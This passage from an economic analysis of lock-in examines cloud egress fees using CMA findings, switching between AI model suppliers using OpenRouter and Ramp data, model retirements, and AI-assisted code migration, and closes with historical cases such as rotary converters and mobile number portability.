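To judge egress fees, the CMA calculated in *Appendix M* what each British customer of the three providers would have paid to move all its data out once. It multiplied the customer's average volume of stored data by the provider's list price and divided the result by the customer's annual cloud spending. It could not use the fees customers actually paid, because customers put off by the fees would pay nothing.

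List prices per gigabyte for moving data fall as the volume rises. In one example from the appendix, a customer pays nothing for the first 100 or 200 gigabytes, five cents a gigabyte for the next 50 terabytes, and four cents a gigabyte for the 50 terabytes after that. Moving about 100 terabytes at those prices would cost $4,500.

For the average customer, moving everything would cost less than 10% of one year's spending, or less than 5% a year if spread over a typical three-year contract. The table shows how the cost varied in 2022, assuming customers paid it all in one year.

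| Cost of moving all data, as a share of annual cloud spending | Share of AWS customers | Share of Microsoft customers | Share of Google customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5% | 80–90% | 80–90% | 70–80% |
| 5–10% | 5–10% | 10–20% | 5–10% |
| 10–15% | 0–5% | 0–5% | 0–5% |
| 15–25% | 0–5% | 0–5% | 0–5% |
| Each band above 25% | 0–5% | 0–5% | 0–5% |

The fee is small for most customers and large for a few. The CMA calculated that for up to a tenth of customers, the fee would cancel out the savings from a 5 to 10% lower price over the length of a contract. The smallest customers would generally pay the most relative to their spending.

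These figures could be too high or too low. The CMA used list prices, but large customers often negotiate discounts. It also assumed that customers move their data only once, although some need to copy it repeatedly while they run two systems. It divided the fee by everything a customer spends on the cloud, which makes the fee look smaller for a program that mainly stores data.

Egress fees can matter more to a customer that wants to use two clouds permanently, because it pays them every month. For average customers spending between £10,000 and £20 million a year, moving about half of their stored data each month would add 5–10% to their bills at the low end and 20–30% at the high end, depending on their size and provider. One provider replied that customers with several clouds typically move less than 10% of their data a month. The CMA answered that they might move more if it were cheaper.

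### Why the technical work costs more

Moving data accounted for £50,000 of our hypothetical hospital's £600,000 switching cost, and rewriting software accounted for £300,000. The data cost was 5% of the hospital's annual cloud spending, in line with the CMA's averages. Real customers described a similar balance. Those interviewed by the research firm Jigsaw for the investigation cited technical problems more often than egress fees as a reason not to switch, according to the CMA's *Appendix O*. One large customer told the CMA that the fees were not among the top five things it considered, and perhaps not in the top ten. Another had never paid more than 0.5% of its monthly bill in egress fees and said the main cost of switching was time and effort.

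Data transfer fees mattered more to customers with a lot of data. One customer moving from Google to AWS called the fees a "key decision maker" in choosing which data to take. A large government department also expected significant charges if it switched.

Estimates of the time needed, collected in the CMA's *Appendix N*, ranged from weeks to more than a year:

| Customer | Time to switch |
|---|---|
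| Start-ups | A few weeks |
| A customer that expected to take one month | About three months |
| A large supermarket | Over a month for its simplest programs, and over a year for the most complex |
| A financial institution | 12 months, occupying about 1,000 employees |
| A company moving one American business from Microsoft to AWS | Planned to take about 18 months, to September 2024 |

If the financial institution's 1,000 employees worked on the move full-time and each cost £80,000, their time would cost £80 million a year. These accounts come from a handful of customers and some are forecasts, so they can't give an average exit time, but they do show why one figure for the whole market would be misleading.

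The CMA's *Appendix K* reports Oracle's argument that the law may prevent government agencies from accepting a short-term loss on switching costs to get a better price or service later. Oracle is a smaller cloud provider that would gain from more switching.

### What happened when leaving became free

Between January and March 2024, Google, AWS and Microsoft each stopped charging egress fees to customers who were leaving, as the EU's Data Act was beginning to restrict such charges. The change was close to a natural experiment, because if the fees had been keeping many customers from leaving, more should have left after they ended.

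Few customers used the offers. AWS said this showed that customers were satisfied, and Microsoft argued that many more would have used them if the fees had been a real barrier. The CMA considered the result inconclusive, partly because the offers came with conditions. Customers had to apply in advance and normally finish within 60 days, which was too short for most of the moves in the table above. AWS and Google gave enough credit to move the data only once. Microsoft's customers had to pay the fees, close their accounts and then claim the money back. Some customers may not have known about the offers, and at least one was still paying standard fees while it moved.

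AWS defended the 60-day limit with two case studies of fast migrations. One company had moved into AWS from its own machines, which is a different task from switching cloud providers, and the other had moved live video channels. AWS also said customers could ask for more time.

The low uptake suggests that the fee was not the deciding factor for most customers, which fits the interviews and the calculated fees. Free exit would cut our hospital's switching cost from £600,000 to £550,000, still more than the £497,000 it would gain from a cheaper supplier. But the experiment can't distinguish satisfied customers from those held back by technical work, since neither group had much reason to apply.

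The offers have since become more generous. In March 2026, AWS and Microsoft agreed to give British customers at least 180 days to leave and to include those leaving only one service (CMA, *Actions on cloud and business software through the UK digital markets competition*, 2026). By October they had dropped the fees, and the CMA next asked them to make logins and access easier to manage across clouds (Stanciuc, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud*, 2026). In November the CMA began collecting evidence from developers on access systems and Kubernetes (CMA, *Business software and cloud services*, 2026).

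### Companies that left

Some companies have left a large cloud provider and published the results. The figures below come from Dropbox's 2018 IPO prospectus and engineering blog; posts by and interviews with 37signals co-owner David Heinemeier Hansson; and Zynga's announcements and press reports about them.

| Company | What it moved from AWS to its own machines | Time | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
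| Dropbox (file storage) | Over 90% of users' data | About two and a half years, including building the system, to October 2015 | $53 million more on its own equipment and sites in 2016 | Net saving of about $75 million over 2016 and 2017 |
| 37signals (business software) | Its applications | About six months, to June 2023 | About $700,000 for servers | Saving of almost $2 million a year |
| Zynga (online games) | Most of its players' activity | About a year, in 2011 | About $100 million for data centres | Announced a return to AWS in 2015 |

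At that rate of saving, 37signals recovered the price of its servers in about four months. Leaving Amazon's storage service took longer. The company kept nearly ten petabytes of files there under a four-year contract that ran until 2025. It spent about $1.5 million on equipment to replace the service, which cost about $1.3 million a year. It expected to run the equipment for less than $200,000 a year. On those figures, the equipment would pay for itself in about 16 months.

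AWS waived roughly $250,000 in egress fees when 37signals moved its data out. The fees were about a fifth of the company's annual storage bill but only 8% of the $3.2 million it had spent on the cloud in 2022, which is the total the CMA's method would use.

Dropbox and 37signals were unusually well placed to leave their cloud providers. Storing files was Dropbox's whole business, so it could design machines for one enormous, fairly predictable task. 37signals had run its own servers before, already employed people who could run them, and used mostly open-source software. A typical hospital, by contrast, has hundreds of programs, many bought from other companies, and few engineers to move them.

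The savings also came from owning machines instead of renting them, so they do not show what a customer would save by moving from one cloud to another. Owning is riskier if demand falls, because a company that rents can rent less. Zynga had built data centres for demand that did not last. Companies whose departures go well also have more reason to publish the figures, so successes are probably overrepresented. None of these three moves would have counted in the CMA's switching rate, which covers only moves between large clouds.

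### Satisfaction and competition for new work

Low switching can reflect satisfaction, as AWS argues. Some large customers told the CMA that they had never considered switching because they were content or had only recently moved to the cloud. One said its provider had "continued to meet and exceed" its needs. But satisfaction can fade after a customer has become dependent. Another customer was at first broadly satisfied with its provider's prices and service, but later reported that the provider was taking a harder line and pushing deals that increased lock-in.

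The CMA also found that many customers think the costs of switching outweigh the benefits. But it did not publish an estimate of how many had turned down a better offer because of those costs, so its evidence that switching is difficult is stronger than its evidence of how many customers are locked in.

The providers also argue that they compete for workloads (the programs and tasks that customers run) rather than whole customers. In a market growing by 30% a year, spending more than doubles in three years. Over half of it is then new, so market shares can change a lot without anyone switching. AWS's share of basic computing and storage fell after 2020 while Microsoft's rose, even though only about one customer in a thousand switched each year. Growth also partly explains how PyTorch overtook TensorFlow.

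However, existing customers do not choose a provider freely each time they add a program. If the hospital wants software to predict missed appointments, that software will need the booking records and access rules, which are already on one cloud, and the staff who understand them. The CMA found that large customers often use several clouds but still spend most of their money with one main provider. It also examined who was winning new customers and revenue, and concluded that AWS and Microsoft were likely to keep their positions. Providers do compete for new work, but competition is probably strongest for a customer's first program and weaker for later ones that have to connect to existing programs.

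### Whether AI services deepen the tie

In July 2025, the CMA found that AI had not yet materially changed competition between cloud providers. AI features played a limited role in customers' choice of provider, and selling access to models was still a small part of the three companies' business. Relatively few customers, mostly AI developers, rented specialised AI chips. The CMA expected AI to matter more over time, and AI use has grown a lot since.

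Some of the customers Jigsaw interviewed expected AI to increase the volume of data they handle and make egress fees more important, which could tie them more closely to their cloud provider. How much the fees matter depends on the kind of data. If our hospital sent a million pages of doctors' notes a month to a model on another cloud, at 10 kilobytes a page, it would move 10 gigabytes, well within the 100 gigabytes a month that AWS and Microsoft let customers move for free. But regularly moving a large archive of scans to train a model elsewhere could be expensive.

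Access rules may tie a hospital to its cloud provider more strongly than data does. An AI agent that reads records and books appointments needs permission for each action, and if the hospital sets these permissions in the provider's own system, every new agent makes leaving harder. AWS and Microsoft have both adopted shared standards for connecting agents to their services, and the CMA thinks these may eventually make it easier to connect programs across clouds or switch providers.

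AI can also do some of the technical work that deters customers from switching providers. The CMA expects coding agents to reduce the effort of switching "at least to a degree", though it has not measured by how much. So far, the providers' own tools have mostly helped customers move into their clouds. Microsoft's migration agent, released in November 2025, was designed mainly to move programs from a customer's own machines into Microsoft's cloud.

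## Model suppliers

Software usually reaches an AI model over the internet, sending text to the supplier and receiving text back. Most suppliers' connections work similarly, so a programmer can often swap one model for another by changing a few lines of code. Moving a database to another cloud is rarely that simple. But how much work it takes to replace a model depends on what the business has built around it.

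### What a business has to change

Suppose our hospital uses models for two jobs. A classifier reads patients' messages and labels each one as an appointment, a prescription or an urgent problem. An agent reads a message, checks the patient's record, finds a free appointment, books it and writes a reply.

| Part | Replacing the classifier's model | Replacing the agent's model |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | Change the address, access key and model name | The same, and replace any features that only the old supplier offers |
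| Prompts (written instructions) | Adjust one page | Rewrite the instructions for each step, including what to do when a step fails |
| Tests | Compare the labels with correct answers | Run whole bookings in a copy of the records system and have staff judge them |
| Fine-tuned version, if there is one | Train the new model on the same labelled messages | Train it on records of complete tasks, if the hospital kept them |
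| Tool connections | Nothing | Check that the new model uses the records and booking systems correctly |
| Stored memory | Nothing | Export the agent's notes on earlier cases, if the supplier allows it |
| Workflow | Very little | Reconsider which actions need a person's approval |
| Staff habits | Very little | Learn which mistakes the new agent makes |

Fine-tuning means training a supplier's model further on the customer's own examples. The hospital can keep the examples, but it usually can't take the fine-tuned model to another supplier. Prompts are easy to copy, but models respond differently to the same wording. An instruction the hospital added to correct one model's behavior may cause a problem in another.

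The two jobs differ most in testing. With 1,000 messages that staff have already labelled, the hospital can test a new classifier in an afternoon. If the new model gets 95% of them right, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points. The agent is harder to test because one mistake can spoil a whole task. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and the agent can't recover from errors:

probability of completing a task of *n* steps = *p*^*n*

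An agent that is 99% reliable at each step completes 82% of its 20-step tasks, while one that is 98% reliable completes only 67%. A one-point drop that hardly matters for the classifier would nearly double the agent's failures. Real agents catch some of their own mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller, but the hospital still has to test complete tasks.

*Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Some 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working AI system in the past year while keeping the rest of the application. Of these, 70% said the swap took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36% said it took more than a month. Only 13% said it took almost no effort. Some companies went back to their old model.

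These figures cover any change of model, including an upgrade to the same supplier's next version, so changing supplier probably takes longer on average. Companies that completed a swap may also have had simpler systems than those that never tried.

Opinion surveys are less helpful. Zapier, which sells automation software, surveyed 500 American executives and found that 89% expected to be able to change AI supplier within a month, but only 42% of those who had tried said it went smoothly, according to Yam News. In an IBM survey, about 70% of executives said that changing their main AI supplier or model would be difficult, according to クラウド Watch's *経営層の約7割が「主要なAIベンダーやAIモデルを切り替えることは難しい」と回答、IBM調査* (2026). Both companies sell products to businesses worried about depending on one supplier, and executives' expectations seem to vary a lot with the question.

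### How users move between models on OpenRouter

Some of the best public data on model use come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) tracks how many tokens (pieces of text) each model processed there during 2025.

New models gained users quickly. The ten leading models in December 2025 handled about 60% of OpenRouter's tokens. The same ten handled about 30% in September, and none of them had existed in February. The leading supplier changed too. Anthropic's share peaked at 50% early in the year, Google's reached just over 40% by the middle, and xAI, the maker of Grok, gained a large share from late August.

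New models often barely reduced use of competitors' models. Demirer and colleagues compared the use of leading models in the 20 days before and after several releases. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 gained a huge share within a week, helped by subsidised prices and free access in a popular coding app. Use of the other leading models continued on trend, so most of Grok's use seems to have been new.

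The 20-day window is too short to rule out slower losses to competitors. If most companies need weeks to replace a model in a working application, many switches would finish after the window closed. Another event in the same weeks could also hide or exaggerate a release's effect.

Customer retention for a model is a poor measure of retention for its supplier, because users often upgrade to another model from the same supplier. Tunguz (2026) found in *The AI Colander* that models keep between a high single-digit percentage and about 40% of their customers by the fifth month, compared with roughly 90% for ordinary business software. If customers left at a constant rate, even a model with 40% retention would lose half of them in less than four months. But a customer who moved from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 would count as lost to the first model while still paying Anthropic.

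Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a student paper, estimated which models users treat as substitutes, using data from August 2025 to February 2026. It divided models into open ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and proprietary ones. In simplified form, its equation is:

ln(*s* / *s*₀) = *α* × ln(price) + *σ* × ln(share within the group) + other factors

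Here *s* is a product's share of the market and *s*₀ is the share of users who choose none of the products. If *σ* is 0, the grouping has no effect on substitution. As *σ* approaches 1, almost all users who leave a product switch to others in the same group. Lisk estimated *σ* at 0.78. When a leading product's price rises by 10%, use of another leading product in the same group rises by about 1.3% on average, but use of a leading product in the other group rises by less than 0.1%.

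Prices for individual models rarely changed, so Lisk had to combine each supplier's models into broad price tiers. A tier's average price could fall simply because its users moved to a cheaper model. He also had to assume the size of the wider market, although the contrast between the groups remained when he varied that assumption. His finding is still consistent with that of Demirer and colleagues, who found that open models cost about 90% less than proprietary ones with similar test scores but accounted for only 25% of OpenRouter's tokens by December 2025.

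Older models also keep some users after better ones appear. Demand for Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained substantial after Anthropic released Claude 4 Sonnet. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* calls this surprising because OpenRouter makes changing models so easy. It suggests that experimenting with new models may be expensive, that developers may have built applications around one model, or that some users may simply prefer the older one. The first two explanations involve switching costs that a shared connection like OpenRouter can't remove.

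OpenRouter's users are far from typical, since they chose a service that exists to make switching easy. According to Demirer and colleagues, they are disproportionately young start-ups that build apps, and programming accounts for nearly half of recent use. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) found that only 5.8% of businesses with AI spending paid for a marketplace or similar service that provides many models in June 2026. The median business in that group spent $248 per employee on AI that month, about 23 times the median for all businesses with AI spending. A hospital with no AI engineers would probably change models much more slowly than these companies.

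Scientists may be more like OpenRouter's users, since a new paper often starts with new code. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked 62 language models across more than 108,000 papers, separating papers that used a model from those that only mentioned it. As the title indicates, models are staying in scientific use for less time.

### How many businesses use more than one model

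A business that already uses two suppliers should find it easier to leave one of them. Demirer and colleagues studied how common this is among more established companies, using data from Microsoft's Azure cloud. The share of firms using only one model in a month fell from over 75% in mid-2023 to slightly more than half in mid-2025. But most firms with several models did over 90% of their work on one of them, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the firms were experimenting.

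This measure counts models rather than suppliers and covers only Azure, where OpenAI's models were by far the most used. It would therefore count a firm with two OpenAI models as multi-homing, but not a firm that used one OpenAI model on Azure and bought Claude directly from Anthropic.

Payments give a better picture of suppliers. Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and pays bills for businesses, records which of its American customers pay for AI. In January 2026, 16% of them paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026). (Ramp gives 8% for a year earlier, which can't be right if only one business in 25 paid Anthropic then, as the same article states.)

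The overlap has grown since. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that in October 44.8% of businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 56.8% paid for any AI. The first two figures together exceed the third by 28.6 percentage points, so at least 28.6% of businesses paid both suppliers, or at least 70% of OpenAI's customers. Ramp's economist had suggested in February that businesses might try a second supplier and then settle on one, but there was little sign of this by October.

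An organization that pays two model suppliers may still be unable to move work from one to the other. If a hospital's programmers use Claude and its administrators use ChatGPT, for example, the hospital has not tested either model on the other group's work. Having both contracts would save some time on purchasing and security approval if it switched one group to the other model, but it would still have to rewrite and test its prompts. OpenRouter's *Dinner is Served* (2026) reports rapid growth in the number of users trying several models, but cautions that many may only be trying each new version of the same model.

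### How long OpenAI's early lead lasted

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and was the clear leader among businesses the following year. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that OpenAI's share of the enterprise market fell from 50% in 2023 to 34% in 2024, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 24% (quoted in Willison, 2024). By these estimates, OpenAI's lead over Anthropic shrank from 38 percentage points to ten in a year.

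Ramp's data are better evidence because they record payments. The table shows the share of businesses that paid each supplier. Most of the figures come from Ramp's monthly updates, including *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025) and *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026). The April 2025 figures are calculated from growth rates in VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026).

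| Month | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | about 32% | about 9% |
| October 2025 | 35.8% | 14.3% |
| January 2026 | 35.9% | 19.5% |
| April 2026 | 32.3% | 34.4% |
| June 2026 | 39.5% | 42.4% |
| August 2026 | 39.8% | 43.8% |
| October 2026 | 40.6% | 44.8% |

Anthropic first passed OpenAI in business adoption in April 2026, according to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*. OpenAI had led among these businesses for almost three and a half years, since the launch of ChatGPT, which is about as long as Betamax led VHS. Unlike VHS, Anthropic has not pulled away. In October it led by only about four percentage points, and 6.3% of businesses were paying a third supplier, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), up from 4.1% a month earlier.

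Both companies' shares rose by seven or eight points between April and June. Such a large simultaneous rise may partly reflect a change in how Ramp counts customers, so comparisons across those months are risky. The order of the two suppliers is more reliable than the size of the change.

Ramp's customers also differ from business as a whole. Сизов (2026) points out in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* that they lean towards technology and that many large companies use other payment systems. The table counts a company with one subscription the same as one that spends millions, even though, according to Kharazian, 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from Ramp's customers.

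OpenAI's lead lasted longer among large companies. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 executives at some of the world's largest companies. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, January 2026) reported that 78% of these companies used OpenAI's models in their operations and 44% used Anthropic's. OpenAI received about 56% of their spending on models. The executives expected this share to fall only to 53% in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*.

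Each investor's figures favour the company it invested in, but that doesn't show that either is wrong. The two investors surveyed different companies in different years. Andreessen Horowitz also left out AI coding start-ups, and coding was one of Anthropic's strongest markets.

### Whether customers moved or added a supplier

OpenAI may have lost the lead because customers left it for Anthropic, or because new work went to Anthropic while OpenAI kept most of its old work. Only the first would be direct evidence that customers can leave.

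For the months before Anthropic took the lead, Ramp's data favour the second explanation. In January 2026, about 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI, and about 4% of each supplier's customers cancelled per month. At that rate, about 1.5% of all businesses in the data would have left OpenAI in January. Anthropic's share of businesses rose by 2.8 points that month, or about 3.5 points before subtracting its own cancellations. So even if every business that left OpenAI had gone to Anthropic, they would have made up only about two-fifths of Anthropic's new customers.

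The similar cancellation rates don't establish Ramp's conclusion that businesses were not switching from OpenAI to Anthropic, because they don't show where departing customers went. A business could move most of its work to Claude and keep a small ChatGPT subscription, which would look like adding a supplier. In April, Anthropic's share rose while OpenAI's fell, which is consistent with switching.

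A cancellation rate of 4% a month is high compared with cloud computing. If it stayed constant, 39% of customers would leave within a year and half within 17 months. The CMA found that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switched each year, but it counted only moves between large providers, whereas Ramp counts every cancellation. Some of Ramp's cancellations were probably businesses giving up a few chat subscriptions, with no prompts or agents to rebuild. *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study of card payments which found that consumers, who have even less to rebuild, also switch or cancel often.

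Wang and colleagues find more signs of lock-in among large companies. They report that many of OpenAI's customers still use older models, often because they adopted them early and the models "work well enough". In their figures, 46% of OpenAI's customers used GPT-5.2, while 75% of Anthropic's used Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5. They conclude that switching costs are rising.

The models' release dates weaken this comparison. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 only in December 2025, less than two months before the survey appeared, whereas Sonnet 4.5 had been available since September. Nearly half of OpenAI's customers adopted the new model in that short time, which suggests that upgrading was easy for many of them. Customers may also keep an older model because it works well enough, and the cloud data has the same ambiguity. Switching costs may be rising, since companies now build more agents, but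 the survey does not measure those costs.

A supplier can keep every early customer and still lose its lead if a newer use becomes much larger. OpenAI was strongest in early uses such as general chatbots, company knowledge and customer support, while Anthropic led in software development and data analysis, which grew later. According to Kharazian, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October 2026. Customer support's share rose from 0.8% to 13.3% between June and October, so suppliers still have large new uses to compete for.

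These data show that an early lead in models gives a supplier little protection when most of the demand is still to come. They are much weaker evidence about whether companies switch models in agents that have been running for two years. The most direct evidence on that is Marshall's survey, in which nearly half of companies had replaced a model inside a working application, which usually took weeks of work. A better test would record which supplier handled each use at the start and end of a year.

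### When a supplier retires a model

Customers may have to change models even if they don't want to, because suppliers retire old ones. Suppliers usually announce a shutdown date first, and after that date any program that calls the model stops working. They remove models from chat apps separately, and *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model here's what happened next* explains that a model can disappear from the app and remain available to customers' software. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, GPT-5 and three other models from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. A doctor who used GPT-4o in the app would have had to change models that day, but a hospital program built on it might have kept running.

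Notice periods have varied widely, according to OpenAI's and Anthropic's lists of retired models.

| Model | Announcement | Shutdown | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex (code-davinci-002) | 20 March 2023 | 23 March 2023 | 3 days |
| OpenAI text-davinci-003 | 6 July 2023 | 4 January 2024 | 6 months |
| Claude 2.1 | 21 January 2025 | 21 July 2025 | 6 months |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 preview | 14 April 2025 | 14 July 2025 | 3 months |
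| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 August 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 11 weeks |

Researchers objected when OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, and OpenAI kept it available to them. Anthropic now promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. That is enough for most of the model swaps in Marshall's survey, although more than a third took over a month. A business with ten applications and one team to convert them would need ten months if each took a month.

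Retirements limit how long a customer can put off the work of moving to a new model, but they also make it relatively cheaper to leave the supplier. Suppose moving our hospital's agent to the same supplier's next model would cost £40,000 and moving it to a competitor's would cost £70,000. While the old model remains available, the competitor has to save the hospital more than £70,000. Once the supplier announces a shutdown, the hospital must spend at least £40,000 anyway, so the competitor only has to save it more than £30,000 compared with the next model. Switching chip suppliers also becomes relatively cheaper when a new generation of chips forces companies to rewrite their fastest code.

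When a supplier retires a model, most customers probably choose another from the same supplier, since they can keep their contract, security approval and tool connections. A retirement is therefore a milder test of lock-in than an order to leave a supplier altogether, such as the one that led the Pentagon to replace Claude. Users who run an open-weight model on their own hardware face no shutdown date, because the supplier can't withdraw their copy.

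## What has kept switching between standards possible

Users have sometimes been able to switch standards even when the old one was widely used. In some cases, engineers built a converter, a device or program that lets incompatible systems work together. In others, companies agreed on a shared interface, buyers secured a second supplier, or everybody switched at the same time. Each approach reduces a different obstacle to switching.

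### Converters

The power station that Thomas Edison's company opened on Pearl Street in New York in 1882 supplied direct current (DC), which flows in one direction. At the low voltage that lamps needed, DC lost so much power in the cables that a station could serve only customers within about a mile. Alternating current (AC), which keeps reversing direction, soon overcame this limit because a transformer could raise its voltage for transmission and lower it again for use. One large station could then supply a whole city. But many city centres already had DC cables, motors and trams.

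The rotary converter, which came into commercial use in the 1890s, connected AC and DC systems by combining an AC motor and a DC generator in one machine. An electricity company could build a large AC station and put converters in its old DC stations without changing its customers' equipment. *L'économie des passerelles technologiques et l'évolution des réseaux* (David and Bunn, 1991) examines how this machine, which it calls a gateway technology, helped AC spread and displace DC in the United States between 1890 and 1910.

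The converter meant that customers did not all have to change at once, but it also gave DC customers less reason to change. Con Edison, the successor to Edison's company, did not stop supplying DC in Manhattan until 2007, 125 years after Pearl Street opened.

A converter replaces one large cost with a smaller one that continues for as long as the old equipment is in use. Suppose our hospital could either pay £300,000 to rewrite its old software for a new cloud or pay £20,000 a year for a program that translates the old software's commands. Ignoring interest, the translator would be cheaper for the first 15 years, but the hospital would still need staff who understood the old commands.

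### AI-written migration code

AI models can now rewrite software for another programming language, cloud or chip. They normally need to do this only once, and the user can then discard the old code, whereas a rotary converter has to keep running to connect AC and DC power systems.

The table shows four recent cases. The figures on Google's advertising system come from *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025). Those on Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, come from Techzine's *Bun switches from Zig to Rust with Claude’s help*. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) covers GitHub's coding assistant, and *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing, 2026) covers AMD's chips.

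| What moved | With AI | Expected without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Google's advertising IDs, from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers | About half the usual time | Hundreds of engineer-years |
| Bun, about 500,000 lines, from the language Zig to Rust | 11 days and about $165,000 | About a year for a team |
| GitHub Copilot's core, over 800,000 lines, from TypeScript to Rust | About 14.5 weeks | Not affordable, according to GitHub |
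| Prompt processing for one Claude model, to AMD chips | About 3 days | Up to 12 months |

The last column relies on estimates by the companies involved, all of which sell AI coding tools. Anthropic also owns Bun. Toub (2026) states in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that GitHub would not have had the resources for the rewrite before coding agents.

Google's estimate is older than the others but covers more of the work, including the time engineers spent finding the code to change, reviewing the changes and releasing them. AI wrote 80% of the changes, but the total time fell by only half. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim et al., 2025) reports similar results for 39 migrations that three developers carried out over a year. AI generated about 74% of the code changes, and the developers estimated that the total time fell by 50%.

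Google had written most of its software for x86 processors and wanted it to run on Arm processors as well. It rebuilt each program for Arm rather than use a converter like Apple's Rosetta, because translated programs run less efficiently. *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (Christopher, Crossan and colleagues, 2025) classified 38,156 changes from this project. About 1% adapted the programs' own code, while 84% altered settings for building, testing and releasing them. Conventional scripts generated most of the settings changes. By then, Google had moved about 30,000 of its more than 100,000 software packages.

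The researchers also tested an AI agent on 245 past problems from the project, and it fixed 30% of them. It had difficulty with fast code for a particular chip and with obscure faults, such as an error in the Arm compiler. The agent used a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a current model would probably do better. Moving between clouds may resemble this project more than Bun's, since much of the work involves settings and access rules.

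AI has improved quickly at rewriting kernels, the part of a program that CUDA ties most closely to Nvidia's chips. *Kaizen* (2026) cites specialised models that correctly translated Nvidia code into vendor-neutral forms in 79 to 82% of cases. By November 2026, Claude had ported or written almost all the kernels it needed to run on AMD chips, according to a company statement quoted by Willison. Earlier moves to a new kind of chip had taken dozens of engineers months. But Anthropic had already run Claude on three other families of chips, so it knew what correct results looked like and had engineers who could check them. Most companies that use CUDA lack both that knowledge and those engineers.

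### What still needs checking

AI can cheaply produce the new code needed for a switch. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, a 2026 industrial case study, an agent took an average of five minutes and $4.19 to move each feature of an old business application. These figures cover only the agent's work. According to *CodeMeepo* (2026), practitioners report that the main cost of changing languages is showing that the new program behaves like the old one.

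*SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could move software to another language, framework, platform or build system on their own. It gave eight models 20 open-source projects, with 6 to 30 hours for each. A reviewing model first checked that the old technology was gone. The new versions then faced tests based on the original programs, 130,118 in total, and a single wrong result meant failure. Finally, six other agents each had an hour to find a difference from the original that the tests had missed.

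Only 28 of 520 migration attempts passed every check. Among the 340 that replaced the old technology, 58% got at least 99% of the test results right, but only 26% got them all right. The six agents then found faults in 60 of the 88 programs that had passed every test. Another 30 attempts preserved the program's behaviour only because they skipped the migration. Rewrites in a new language scored 5.6 out of 100, compared with 31.4 for changes of build system.

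Companies have released stronger models since August, so the pass rate is probably out of date. The test also allowed no human help. But its strict standard suits a hospital, where a program that gets 1% of drug doses wrong is dangerous.

Another problem with replacing programs already in use is that customers often depend on behaviour that nobody wrote a test for. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes replacing the software through which customers reach Claude. Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week. The company then checked the new system against the old one, using teams of agents to track down differences. Tests can also miss risks inside the code. Vaughan (2026), in *Agent-Driven Codebase Rewrites*, reports that the Rust version of Bun passed 99.8% of the existing tests but contained 13,365 "unsafe" blocks, sections in which Rust does not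 fully check how the program uses memory. That version went into Anthropic's Claude Code in June, and "barely anyone noticed", according to an account of the rewrite quoted by Willison (2026).

The cost of checking limits how much cheaper AI can make a move. Let *w* be the share of the rewriting budget that goes on producing code, and suppose AI makes that part *k* times cheaper. Then:

new cost = old cost × (1 − *w* + *w*/*k*)

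If our hospital spends 40% of its £300,000 rewriting budget on producing code and AI makes that part ten times cheaper, the budget falls to £192,000. The total switching cost falls from £600,000 to £492,000, just below the £497,000 that the hospital would gain from a cheaper supplier. Making the code free would save only another £12,000, while halving the cost of checking would save £90,000.

The AI model that does the conversion can also become unavailable. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely recalls that when he met Bun's creator, US export controls had cut off access to Fable, the Claude model used for the rewrite. An organisation that plans to use AI to leave its supplier should have more than one model that can do the job.

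### Shared interfaces

A mobile phone number used to be tied to one network, because other networks used its first digits to route calls. Anyone who changed networks had to give friends and customers a new number. Number portability removed this restriction by using a shared database. Before connecting a call, a phone company looks up which network now serves the number.

From 24 November 2003, American mobile networks had to let customers keep their phone numbers when they switched networks. Minjung Park studied prices in more than 100 local markets before and after the change in *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability* (2011). Average prices fell by about 1% for plans with the fewest minutes, 5% for medium plans and 7% for the largest. This makes sense if heavy users had the most to lose by changing their number. However, mobile prices were also changing for other reasons.

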